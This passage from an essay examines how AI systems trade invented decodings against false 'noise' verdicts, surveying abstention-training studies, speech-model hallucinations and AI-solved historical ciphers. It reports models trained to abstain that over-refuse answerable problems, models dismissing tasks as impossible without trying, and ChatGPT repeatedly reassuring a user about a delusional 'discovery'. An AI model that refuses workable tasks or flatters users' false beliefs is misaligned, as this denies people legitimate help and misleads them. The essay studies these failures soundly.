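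A model has different evidence for judging a ciphertext than for judging a factual question. In a question about an obscure court case, it might detect that the name is unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity is a poor guide for ciphertexts because nearly every one is new to the model, including those it can easily solve. The model usually has to try some methods to determine whether they work, and its confidence should depend on what it tried. Twenty failed Caesar shifts are weak evidence of noise, since there are 25 possible shifts and many other ciphers.

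It may even be a mistake to discourage guessing at that stage. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful in other work, such as programming. They are also useful in codebreaking, where a solver has to try many wrong keys and words and can check each one against the ciphertext. The error is to present an unchecked guess as the message. A model trained to abstain whenever it was unsure might stop before trying anything and wrongly classify a real message as noise.

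AbstentionBench gives some direct evidence that the skill doesn't transfer reliably. The models it tested went from nearly perfect recall on one dataset to almost none on another, although both contained plain-English questions. None of its six groups of questions involves decoding a string, a task that differs more from each group than the groups differ from one another.

### Who knows that an input is empty?

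All these measures compare a verdict with the truth, so they require inputs for which the truth is known. Researchers can easily show that an input holds a message by producing a reading that others can check. But in practice they can know that an input holds no message only if they know how it was made. They can be sure about a string they generated at random, but not about the Voynich manuscript.

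Most studies therefore make their own empty inputs, which can differ from real ones in ways that reveal which inputs are empty. For three mathematics and science datasets in AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues took answerable problems and deleted everything before the final question. This is a sensible way to make many examples with little effort, and each has a matching answerable version. But the unanswerable versions are always shorter, and a question about "the remaining apples" looks odd when no apples have been mentioned. A model could learn to spot such questions without being able to tell whether an ordinary-looking problem lacks information needed to solve it. Deleting the background also doesn't guarantee that the question is unanswerable, since the final sentence may sometimes contain enough information.

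Studies of hidden messages and ciphers have had the same problem. Bai and colleagues' detector may only have learned to recognize GPT-2's writing, and the filenames in ACTS revealed the cipher. ACTS also has no files containing messages to compare with its encrypted random bytes. The noise controls for EEG decoders were better matched because the researchers paired random numbers with the same sentences as the real recordings.

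The easiest undecodable strings to make are random letters generated by a computer. All the letters are about equally common in these strings, so a model could learn to call any text with that property noise. It would then call Kryptos K4 noise, although K4 contains a message and only looks random. It might also mistake the more patterned gibberish that people produce for a message. Gaskell and Bowern used volunteers' gibberish in their study of the Voynich manuscript, but gibberish written for an experiment may differ from a medieval forger's or from accidental typing.

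Researchers who use existing material have to rely on other people's labels. In Barański and colleagues' test of Whisper, if the labels missed any speech, a correct transcript of it would have looked like an invention. Researchers who study hidden messages in pictures usually assume that ordinary photographs contain none. This is reasonable because hidden messages seem to be very rare, but nobody has checked every photograph.

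A label that says a message is unrecoverable can also go out of date. For one dataset, FreshQA, AbstentionBench counts a question as unanswerable if the answer has changed since the models were trained, so the label depends on which models are being tested. For ciphers, the label also depends on the tools and documents available. In 2017 a tester could reasonably have taken Urquhart's Cyphral Distich from a list of famous unsolved ciphers and labelled it unrecoverable. If that label had stayed in place until 2026, the test would have marked a correct solution as an invented decoding.

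## Training models to decline to decode

The closest published case of training a model to return nothing is in speech recognition. OpenAI's Whisper tends to transcribe traffic noise and door slams as words. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) retrained part of the model to leave the transcript blank for such sounds.

### Blank transcripts for street noise

Whisper's decoder, the half of the model that writes the text, is a stack of layers with 20 attention heads each. An attention head works out how strongly each earlier token should influence the next one. Wang and colleagues suspected that a few heads caused most of the invented words. They worked in three steps:

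1. They ran Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 clips of street noise lasting up to four seconds. Any transcript that was not blank counted as a hallucination.
2. They switched off one head at a time, then several together, and ran the clips again.
3. They froze everything in the model except the three worst heads and retrained those on 105 hours of noise and music. The correct transcript for every training clip was blank.

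To check that the model could still transcribe speech, they measured its word error rate on LibriSpeech, a set of recordings of people reading books aloud, which has an easier and a harder part:

| Version of Whisper | Noise clips with invented words | Word errors, easier speech | Word errors, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Three heads switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
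| Three heads retrained, 3 passes | 69.79% | 2.16% | 4.08% |
| Three heads retrained, 5 passes | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Whole decoder retrained, 3 passes | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

The original model wrote something for almost every clip, and for 55% of them it wrote "so". With three attention heads switched off, it wrote something for only 24% of clips, so the paper attributes over 75% of the hallucinations to those heads. Retraining the heads for five passes through the training data worked better, cutting hallucinations by 84% while raising the word error rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

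The attribution to three heads is less precise than it sounds. The retraining covered heads 1, 6 and 11 in every layer, but heads in different layers have no particular connection just because they share a number. The effects also aren't additive, since switching off heads 1 and 11 together left more hallucinations than switching off head 1 alone. The paper describes 12 other heads as robust to noise because switching any of them off raised the hallucination rate, but the rate was already 99.97%, which left only three clips that could raise it.

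The last row of the table shows how this kind of training can fail. A word error rate of 100% is what a model gets if it prints nothing, because every spoken word counts as missing. All the training clips were noise, so a model that always printed nothing would have been right on every clip. The version with three retrained heads was trained on the same noise-only data, but it could still transcribe speech because most of the decoder was frozen and training stopped in time. With further passes, the word error rate began to climb more steeply.

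Wang and colleagues chose the heads and the number of passes using the same recordings on which they report their results, so the figures would probably be somewhat worse on new ones. They did not test a second collection of noise, speech mixed with noise, or languages other than English. LibriSpeech contains clearly read sentences, so results on it can't show whether the retrained model would fail to transcribe a faint voice in a noisy street. Messages that someone could read with effort are the equivalent in decoding, and they are the ones a model is most likely to mistake for noise.

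The design of the model matters too. Without any retraining, Conformer-CTC, a different speech recogniser, invented words for only 13.5% of the clips. Models of this kind give each short slice of sound a label, which can be "nothing here". Whisper instead has to write a transcript token by token, as a chat model writes an answer.

### Fine-tuning on questions a model gets wrong

Most work on teaching language models to abstain has used factual questions and mathematics. In *R-Tuning*, an early method, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model every question in a training set and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then wrote a new training set that gave the correct answer to each question, followed by "I am sure" if the model had got it right and "I am unsure" if it had not. Fine-tuning on this set was meant to teach the model to recognize what it did not know.

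After being trained to refuse, LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, refused 97% of the unanswerable questions in a collection called SelfAware. It had refused 28% before this training, and only 12% when fine-tuned on correct answers instead. But the refusal tests contained only questions a model should refuse, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

A later experiment suggests that this danger is real. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built their own version of R-Tuning, in which "I don't know" replaced the answer to any question that the model had failed 256 times in a row. They trained the model on factual questions and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 83% of these problems before the training, but afterwards it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%.

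Some of these abstentions may have been justified, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions, without any "I don't know" answers, also badly damaged the model's ability to do mathematics. That version never abstained and solved only 16% of the problems.

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) identifies two reasons why models trained to say "I don't know" refuse too much. The first is a static conflict, in which two questions that look alike to the model have opposite labels because the model could answer one but not the other. The second is a dynamic conflict, in which the model becomes able to answer some questions during fine-tuning while their label is still "I don't know". *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) lists both over-abstention and continued hallucination as possible results of this kind of fine-tuning.

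Ciphertexts would be prone to both conflicts. Two strings of 60 letters can look alike even if one is a solvable message and the other is not. A model that learns a new technique during training, or gains access to a computer, may be able to read ciphertexts it failed to read during labeling. An "I am unsure" label in R-Tuning records what one model could do at one time, so it is closer to a verdict of "undetermined" than to one of "noise".

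### A reward of zero for abstaining

In reinforcement learning, the score can treat a wrong answer differently from no answer. Wei and colleagues used this reward:

- +1 for a correct answer
- 0 for an abstention
- −1 for a wrong answer

Under the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues with the threshold at 50%, answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

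During training, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the method compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, a reward that only distinguishes right answers from everything else gives both −1. Neither has an advantage, so the model learns nothing from them. With the three-way reward, the abstention gets 0 and the wrong answer gets −1. The average is −0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1. In a group where most answers are right, the average is above zero, so an abstention has a negative advantage.

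The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, another open model from Meta, on CRAG, a set of factual questions that came with retrieved documents. The last two rows vary the reward for abstaining:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Version of R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reward for right or not right | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
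| Abstention earns +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |
| Abstention costs 0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |

The usual binary reward, which scores an answer only as right or not, produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention. The three-way reward lowered accuracy by about four points and halved the errors. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest.

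It also avoided the collapse on school mathematics, where it abstained on 2.7% of problems and solved 84.6%. But when a Qwen model of similar size was tested without retrieved documents, the share of CRAG questions it answered correctly fell from 30.6% to 24.9% after the training.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving a reward of +1 for "I don't know" on questions the model could not answer before training. This made the results slightly worse. They attribute this to the labels, which stayed fixed as the model learned, another example of the dynamic conflict.

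In decoding, only a verdict of "undetermined" would score zero, as under Kalai and colleagues' rule. Scoring a verdict of "noise" as +1 or −1 would require knowing whether the string contains a message, whereas TruthRL's scoring doesn't require knowing whether a question is answerable.

### A reward for honest confidence

Abstaining is all or nothing, whereas a model can also give an answer and state a probability that it is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with a method called RLCR. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

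R = c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence and only 0.01 at 10%.

One might worry that a model would choose answers it knows to be wrong, because it can be perfectly calibrated about those. The arithmetic rules this out. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

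p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

This is largest when q equals p, where it equals p². So the model does best by picking the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

The choice of the Brier score matters because the logarithmic score, another standard measure of honest confidence, can favor a deliberately wrong answer over a real attempt. With the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns zero.

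Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which needs facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model answered 63.0% of questions correctly and had an expected calibration error of 0.37, the error it would have if it reported full confidence in every answer. With RLCR, it answered 62.1% correctly and had an error of 0.03. On mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

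The calibration only partly carried over to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, including mathematics and general knowledge, the HotpotQA model had a calibration error of 0.21. This was lower than the 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and the 0.40 before any training, but still large. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

This reward does not penalize a wrong answer given at zero confidence. A model trained with it on undecodable strings could therefore keep inventing decodings while correctly stating that each is almost certainly wrong. That would be honest, but a reader who copied a decoding without its stated confidence would have a false document.

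### Refusals lost and regained

Training a model only to give right answers can make it less likely to refuse unanswerable problems. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 problems from mathematics competitions and other sources. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable problems in a human-written set before the training and 8% afterwards. The other three models also refused less.

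They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini made these from the originals, for example by deleting a necessary fact or making a condition vague. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem, 1 for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
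| Refused, unanswerable problems written by people | 8% | 85% |
| Refused, unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Refused, unanswerable problems made by o3-mini | 2% | 90% |
| Solved, GSM8K | 90% | 85% |
| Solved, MATH-500 | 72% | 72% |
| Solved, AMC 2023 (a competition) | 57% | 50% |

The first row is good evidence that the model had not merely learned to recognise o3-mini's editing, since people wrote those problems. The second row is harder to interpret because the factual test contained no answerable questions. Shi and colleagues present the 99% as a sign that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge in general, but a model that refused every factual question would get the same result.

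A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, did not recover after training on the 10% mixture. It refused only 1% of o3-mini's unanswerable problems, and it didn't change much until the mixture was raised to 30%. Some of the training labels were also wrong, since two of the researchers checked 300 of o3-mini's problems by hand and found that only 87% were properly unanswerable.

This reward comes closer than TruthRL's to training a noise verdict, because a refusal earns it only if the problem has no answer. It also creates an incentive to refuse hard problems. Suppose a problem is unanswerable with probability u, and the model solves it with probability p if it is answerable. The expected reward is u for refusing and (1 − u)p for answering. If the model can't tell which problems o3-mini altered, u is 0.1, and the model maximizes its expected reward by refusing whenever p is below about 11%, even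 though nine in ten of those problems have an answer. If half the training problems are unanswerable, such a model does best by refusing every problem it isn't certain to solve.

The models could partly tell the problems apart, so they did not go that far. Still, with a 50% mixture, the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on answerable problems fell from about 36% to 25%. The same reward would encourage a model trained on ciphertexts to call the hardest ones noise, and this effect would depend on how much noise the training set contained. The proportion of noise in training would therefore affect how the model classified strings from quite different sources.

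Shi and colleagues also added a sentence to every problem telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained with a similar instruction in half of its prompts. When the researchers left the instruction out of all the test prompts, the model stopped refusing, and its accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. Users seldom supply such an instruction, just as they seldom state a penalty for errors.

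### Noticing a gap and acting on it

To abstain on a problem with a missing fact, a model has to detect that the fact is missing and then decline to answer. AbstentionBench had found that reasoning models often express doubt but answer anyway. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) investigated which of these two abilities training changes.

They trained Qwen3-4B on a single problem, which asks for the cost of a payphone call but leaves out the initial rate. A frozen copy of the model received the problem together with an instruction to abstain if it was unanswerable. The copy in training received only the problem. Ten rounds of training moved its next-token probabilities towards those of the frozen copy. (The measure of the distance between them was relative entropy, the quantity in Cachin's bound.)

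On a test of 744 questions, training raised the model's success rate on the unanswerable ones from 47% to 86% and lowered it on the answerable ones from 90.6% to 87.1%. Putting the instruction in the prompt, without any training, achieved 75% on the unanswerable questions and 90% on the answerable ones.

Before the training, in its reasoning, the model pointed out the problem with nearly four in five unanswerable questions, but in 43% of those cases it went on to give an unsupported answer. After the training, it did so in 4.5%. Li and Gu also built a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations, and it separated answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well before and after the training. Evidently, the model could already notice the gaps, and the training taught it to act on them.

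The model had also learned more than how to recognize a payphone problem. Training on the same problem with the missing rate restored brought no improvement, while training on short prompts that had no numbers and lacked a necessary fact worked nearly as well as training on the original problem. However, longer training made the models decline more of the difficult graduate-level science questions. Li and Gu explain that on these questions, gaps in a model's own knowledge resemble missing premises.

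### What would have to carry over

No published study appears to have trained a language model to distinguish undecodable strings from readable ciphertexts. Bafna and colleagues' experiment with scrambled alphabets comes fairly close, but they tested GPT-5.1 without training a model. They also report that when the prompt listed the meanings of words, the model often translated these into the language it had guessed instead of deciphering the text. The case for training models to identify noise therefore has to rest on results from speech, factual questions and mathematics.

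Someone who reads the payphone problem can point to the missing rate, but an undecodable string has no comparable feature. Good ciphertext looks like random letters, so a model has no internal sign of the difference that training could teach it to act on. The verdict that no message can be recovered is still correct for both strings if the reader has no key. Messages that someone can read only after a lot of work, such as Tomokiyo's running-key challenge, are more difficult. Its letters also look fairly random at first, and the evidence that it is readable appears only once a solver has made some progress.

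A noise verdict therefore depends on what the model has tried, but none of these rewards depends on that. An immediate "I don't know" earns as much as one that follows hours of attempts. Li and Gu consider it a benefit that their model's reasoning on unanswerable questions shrank from about 4,500 tokens to 2,100. Shorter reasoning is sensible when a fact is missing, because more reasoning can't supply it, but it would produce false noise verdicts on difficult ciphertexts.

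A model trained to decline might learn what undecodable means, or only what the training noise looks like, and the evidence from other subjects is mixed. The payphone experiment and the results on problems written by people suggest that a model can learn something more general than its examples. But in both cases the model could check the problem for a missing fact, and without such a check it may rely on appearances. The *Calm-Whisper* results don't show whether the model detects the absence of speech or recognises common background sounds, because either ability would lead it to leave street noise blank and transcribe an audiobook. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a study of how individual training examples affect abstention, cites earlier findings that models trained to abstain in one domain often fail to do so in others.

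A model that has learned not to invent answers can still make other unsupported claims. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about features of the game Minecraft that were too new for them to know. When asked about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B with reasoning switched on replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and would give no protection, although the item exists and gives four points of protection.

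When the models had no documents to consult, 32% of their responses to such questions denied that something in the question existed. Switching on reasoning made 8 of 13 models less likely to admit that they didn't know, and denials were the most common replacement. Thakur and colleagues count a denial as a failure even if it is true, because the model had no grounds for it. A model makes the same mistake if it can't read a string and says that somebody typed it at random.

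## What a false noise verdict and an invented decoding cost

How readily a model should decline to decode an input depends on what its mistakes cost. C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in two papers, from 1957 and 1970, the first of which was about machines that recognise characters. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and an abstention costs c. If the best available answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average. A classifier should therefore answer only if

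p > 1 − c

and abstain otherwise.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses an example with two possible answers and c = 0.2. The classifier outputs yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, outputs no if it is below 20%, and abstains in between. It doesn't need the exact probability, because 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. If c is 0.5 or more, it never has to abstain, since one of the two answers always has at least an even chance. Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers produces the same cutoff, with t = 1 − c.

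### An illustrative example

A model can propose a reading, call the input noise, or answer "undetermined", and a wrong reading and a false noise verdict may not be equally harmful. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that the penalty is 20 for a wrong reading, 10 for a false noise verdict, and 1 for "undetermined", because someone then has to search further. The model has found a reading that is 70% likely to be right. There is a 20% chance that the input holds no recoverable message, and a 10% chance that it holds a different one.

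| Verdict | Chance of being wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reading | 30% | 20 | 6 |
| Noise | 80% | 10 | 8 |
| Undetermined | – | – | 1 |

"Undetermined" has by far the lowest expected penalty, even though the reading is probably right. With these penalties, the model should present a reading only if it is more than 95% sure of it, and give a noise verdict only if it is more than 90% sure that there is nothing to recover. Whenever the penalty for further search is small compared with that for either error, the model should be nearly certain before it gives either of the other two verdicts.

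Now suppose the model has searched and found no reading at all. Every message in the pile is recoverable, and the search finds 80% of them. If b is the base rate, the chance that an input still holds a message after the search has failed is

0.2b / (0.2b + 1 − b)

and a noise verdict costs ten times that on average. The last three columns give the cheapest verdict at three prices for further search:

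| Base rate | Chance of a message | Cost of a noise verdict | Search costs 0.1 | Search costs 1 | Search costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.02 | Noise | Noise | Noise |
| 10% | 2.2% | 0.22 | Undetermined | Noise | Noise |
| 50% | 16.7% | 1.67 | Undetermined | Undetermined | Noise |
| 99% | 95.2% | 9.52 | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |

The same failed search can justify a noise verdict on a string from a source where messages are rare, but not on a passage in an ambassador's letter. The effort a search takes also varies from one input to the next. Trying all 25 Caesar shifts takes almost no time, while looking for a lost codebook could take years. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this variation by giving each input its own abstention cost.

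Calling inputs "undetermined" can incur a larger penalty than calling them noise. At a base rate of 1%, 10 of 1,000 inputs hold messages. If the search recovers eight of them, two messages remain among the other 992 inputs. Calling all 992 noise incurs a total penalty of 20, whereas calling them undetermined incurs 992. The example also assumes that one more search would resolve an undetermined input. If that search might fail, the penalty for "undetermined" is higher than the table shows.

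*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Rough probabilities are often good enough. If the search finds only 40% of messages instead of 80%, the chance in the second row rises from about 2% to 6%, and noise is still the verdict with the lowest expected cost when further search has a cost of 1. For ciphers, even a rough figure can be hard to get, because the share of messages a search would find depends on methods nobody has thought of trying.

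### The case for fearing false noise verdicts more

A wrong reading is easier to catch than a false noise verdict because other people can test it. If people accept a false noise verdict and stop looking for a message, nobody discovers the error or counts it.

In March 1809 Napoleon told his stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, to send a coded message to General Marmont, whose troops in Dalmatia were cut off from the rest of the French army. The message gave the positions and strength of French and allied forces shortly before Austria attacked. No historian had fully deciphered it when Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a blurry scan from a 1969 French army journal.

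The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that the model counted about 1,300 marks on 24 lines and sorted them into 155 different signs. It then matched the letter with a partial key of 33 letter values, which a historian had catalogued but nobody had linked to this message. The model wrote a solver that worked out the rest, except for five signs that occur only once and remain ambiguous.

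The letter had been in an online academic archive. Church told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that historians "have more important problems to solve", so many such ciphers go unattended. Nobody had called this one noise, but neglect had the same effect as a noise verdict would have.

Tomokiyo told AFP in October 2026 that people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his unsolved list since mid-September. Anyone who had marked the whole list as noise at the start of September would have been proved wrong about more than half of it within weeks. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because a model has less related material to work from.

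Failure to decode a message with a known key is not evidence that the message is noise either. Researchers have reconstructed a key that decodes many of the coded letters John Armstrong sent from Paris to James Madison, then US Secretary of State, but it doesn't decode one from 20 February 1808. In Cryptiana's *Decoding Armstrong's Letter* (2025), Tomokiyo concludes that this letter uses a different code and passes on a request from the editor of Madison's papers for help.

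These examples all come from historical documents, which almost always contain a message, so they are weak evidence of how often it would be wrong to call a random-looking string from a stranger noise.

Models may also declare a problem hopeless without working on it. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic had Claude Mythos look for flaws in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and in a weakened version of AES. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes their prompts, and in one they complain that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". Claude found flaws in both, though neither affects systems in use. The complaint is a remark made during the work, not a measurement, but anyone who had accepted the model's first impression would have missed both results.

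A noise verdict can give readers something to check if it comes with an account of how the text was made. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (Breen, 2026), the historian Benjamin Breen describes asking GPT-6 Astra about *Liber Loagaeth*, a supposedly coded book that the Elizabethan scholar John Dee believed angels had dictated through his assistant Edward Kelley. The model concluded that the book is not in code and consists almost entirely of nonsense syllables. It also compared repetition in the text with the dates in Dee's diary and found that Kelley began repeating himself more after a particular date.

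Other historians can test that claim against the diary. Breen finds the verdict sensible, since Kelley was "pretty clearly a charlatan". But the verdict is weaker than a solution would be, because text that looks like nonsense can be a cipher, as the Naibbe cipher showed for the Voynich manuscript, and a scribe enciphering a real message might also grow lazy.

### Sentences that nobody spoke

Speech transcription provides the best evidence of what inventions look like outside a laboratory. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues sent 13,140 short recordings, nearly 40 hours in all, to OpenAI's Whisper in spring 2023. The speakers talked about their lives, retold fairy tales or described pictures. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

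The researchers ran Whisper on the recordings twice, because its inventions usually change from run to run. They then checked by hand the transcripts that differed between runs and were longer than what the speaker had said. They confirmed inventions in 187 recordings, or 1.4%, about five per hour of audio. They would have missed any invention that was the same in both runs, so the true number may be higher.

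Researchers classed 38% of Whisper's inventions as harmful. One speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had "killed a number of people". Other transcripts gained invented names, illnesses or family relationships. The 38% figure describes the harm such text could do in a medical or court record, since the researchers did not follow anyone whose record contained it. Inventions were more common for people who paused longer, as many people with aphasia do. People with aphasia may also find it hardest to correct a transcript.

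*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, compared six commercial services. All had word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia. The paper argues that this measure hides inventions because it ignores what the wrong words mean. In a 1,000-word transcript, an invented sentence of eight words adds only 0.8 points, even if it names a drug that nobody prescribed. The transcripts date from October 2023, so they don't show how the services perform now.

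Speech models still produce text from silence and noise. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that Whisper large-v3, which still has about 4.6 million downloads a month, produced words for 26 of 42 silent clips. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four other speech models on noise recordings, and they produced text for 25% to 36% of the files. The paper's own model, which learned to represent its uncertainty about the sound, did so for 4.5%.

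Zolkepli also measured how much real speech the models missed. A version of Whisper that other developers had trained partly on noise wrote words for only seven of the 42 silent clips, but it recovered 41% of spoken phrases, compared with 70% for OpenAI's original. Across five versions of Whisper, the ones that invented less text generally missed more speech.

This trade-off is not inevitable. Zolkepli collected the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", and used a speech synthesiser to make recordings of them. The new training set paired these recordings with their correct transcripts, and noise with blank transcripts. The best resulting model wrote words for one of the 42 silent clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 48% of a set of real recordings without speech, down from nearly 100%.

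### Chatbots that confirm a discovery

Invented text can appear in a transcript regardless of what anyone wants, but a chatbot can also keep confirming what a user hopes is true. The best-documented case involves Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto with no history of mental illness. In May 2025, he talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks, and Fortune (2025) puts the conversation at more than a million words.

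Michigan Public (2026) reports that ChatGPT told Brooks his new mathematics could break encryption, and that Brooks came to think he had uncovered a message from aliens. According to a summary of the New York Times investigation, *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (Hill and Freedman, 2025), he repeatedly asked whether it was real, and ChatGPT always reassured him. He contacted cybersecurity agencies, and his health, work and family life suffered. He came out of the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

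According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), Brooks has since sued OpenAI, claiming that its product caused his delusion and ruined his reputation. One case can't show how common such conversations are, and this one involved a 2025 version of ChatGPT. But it shows why asking a chatbot to confirm its own claim is a poor check. The answer came from the same model and drew on the same conversation, so it wasn't independent evidence.

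### Who pays for the checking

Most people who receive an invented decoding from a chatbot are harmed less than Brooks was, but some send it to an expert. Gizmodo's *Chatbots have convinced idiots that they cracked the code* reports that Sanborn was already charging $50 to review proposed solutions to Kryptos, yet chatbots still markedly increased submissions. GCHQ had to deal with hundreds of proposed readings of the pigeon's message before chatbots existed.

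The Voynich Ninja is a forum for research on the Voynich manuscript. In a post there, *Your LLM Slop Theory*, tavie (2025) jokes about the year's "flood of LLM slop theories" and offers readers a table for generating their own. The forum has a section called ChatGPTPrison. In another post, *interesting*, Koen G (2025) announces a zero-tolerance policy towards AI-generated solutions, saying they are always nonsense and waste readers' time.

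That policy is understandable, but it treats every AI-assisted claim as noise before anyone has read it. If someone solves the manuscript with AI, people who could confirm the solution may refuse to look. Large numbers of invented decodings can therefore lead to false noise verdicts by using up the time and goodwill of the people who check claims.

Even a correct solution can take much longer to check than to produce. Claude Fable 5.1 solved Urquhart's shorter cipher in 44 minutes. Nine days after Jaff published the solution, a commenter on *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) linked to a supposed refutation, and others still had doubts about the source text.

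### When an invention is cheap to refute

An invented decoding is arguably less dangerous than a false noise verdict if the solver provides a key that anyone can apply mechanically to a long text. Other people can then refute the invention, whereas a false noise verdict goes unnoticed. Church told Live Science in *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'* (2026) that his solution is "mechanically testable" and that an incorrect key had essentially no chance of producing coherent, historically consistent text.

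Shannon's arithmetic supports this. If each of the 155 signs stood for one letter, the key would contain at most about 730 bits. At 3.2 bits a letter, 1,300 letters supply about 4,200 bits of redundancy. The 3.2-bit figure is for English and the letter is in French, and signs for syllables or whole words would add some freedom, but the margin is large. Part of the key also existed before anyone tried it on this letter. Church published the transcription, the tables and the programs, so a sceptic could rerun the work.

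Another easy check is whether separate solvers agree, because people working apart are unlikely to make the same series of lucky mistakes. The National Archives' *Secret diplomatic message deciphered after 350 years* credits the same solution to Matthew Brown, who worked alone, and to a team of three. The sender had shuffled the text in 20 columns and added meaningless letters, and without the original key nobody can be certain how many letters were added.

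The reply fails when the text is short or the rules are loose. A false name for the Zodiac killer can fit the 13-symbol cipher, so a refutation has to show how many other names would also fit. K4's rule that a claimant must show the method helps only if the method leaves the claimant few choices. At the far end of Láng's typology, a claim can be too vague to refute. One AI-assisted Voynich theory quoted on the forum holds that certain breaks between symbols near a drawing of a pool "denote subconscious or ritual phase shifting", which gives no key that anyone could try on another page.

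Inventions in ordinary prose can be hard to notice. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* separates errors that make no sense, such as "the upper left K9 is measly angulated", from errors that read well. Some systems turned "upper right canine" into "upper left canine", which could lead a dentist to treat the wrong tooth. This is a mishearing, not a wholly invented sentence, but both can look like a normal record, so a reader may have no reason to check the recording that would reveal the error.

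### Archives, investigations, transcripts and a user in distress

In an archive, a false noise verdict is probably a worse error than an invented reading. Most cipher passages there hold messages, and the verdict can leave a readable document unread for another century. An invented reading can mislead historians who cite it, but they can return to the original. Leaving a passage undetermined does little harm because the letters will still be there next year, and it does less as AI makes another attempt easier.

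Hidden messages are usually rare on a suspect's phone, but an investigator doesn't know how rare, and often has a deadline. Missing a real message could let a crime go ahead, and inventing one could help convict someone. Koenecke and colleagues give the example of a court transcript containing claims that a defendant never made. A verdict of "undetermined" may lead to an expensive further search, but it doesn't present a guess as evidence, although a jury might still take it as a hint that a message exists.

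In a clinic, a visible gap in a transcript is often easy to repair because the doctor can ask the patient again. A fluent but invented sentence gives the doctor no reason to ask. This favours a system that leaves doubtful audio blank, as long as it marks the gap. Silently dropping a patient's words can do as much damage as adding some, and Zolkepli's figures show that quiet models do drop words.

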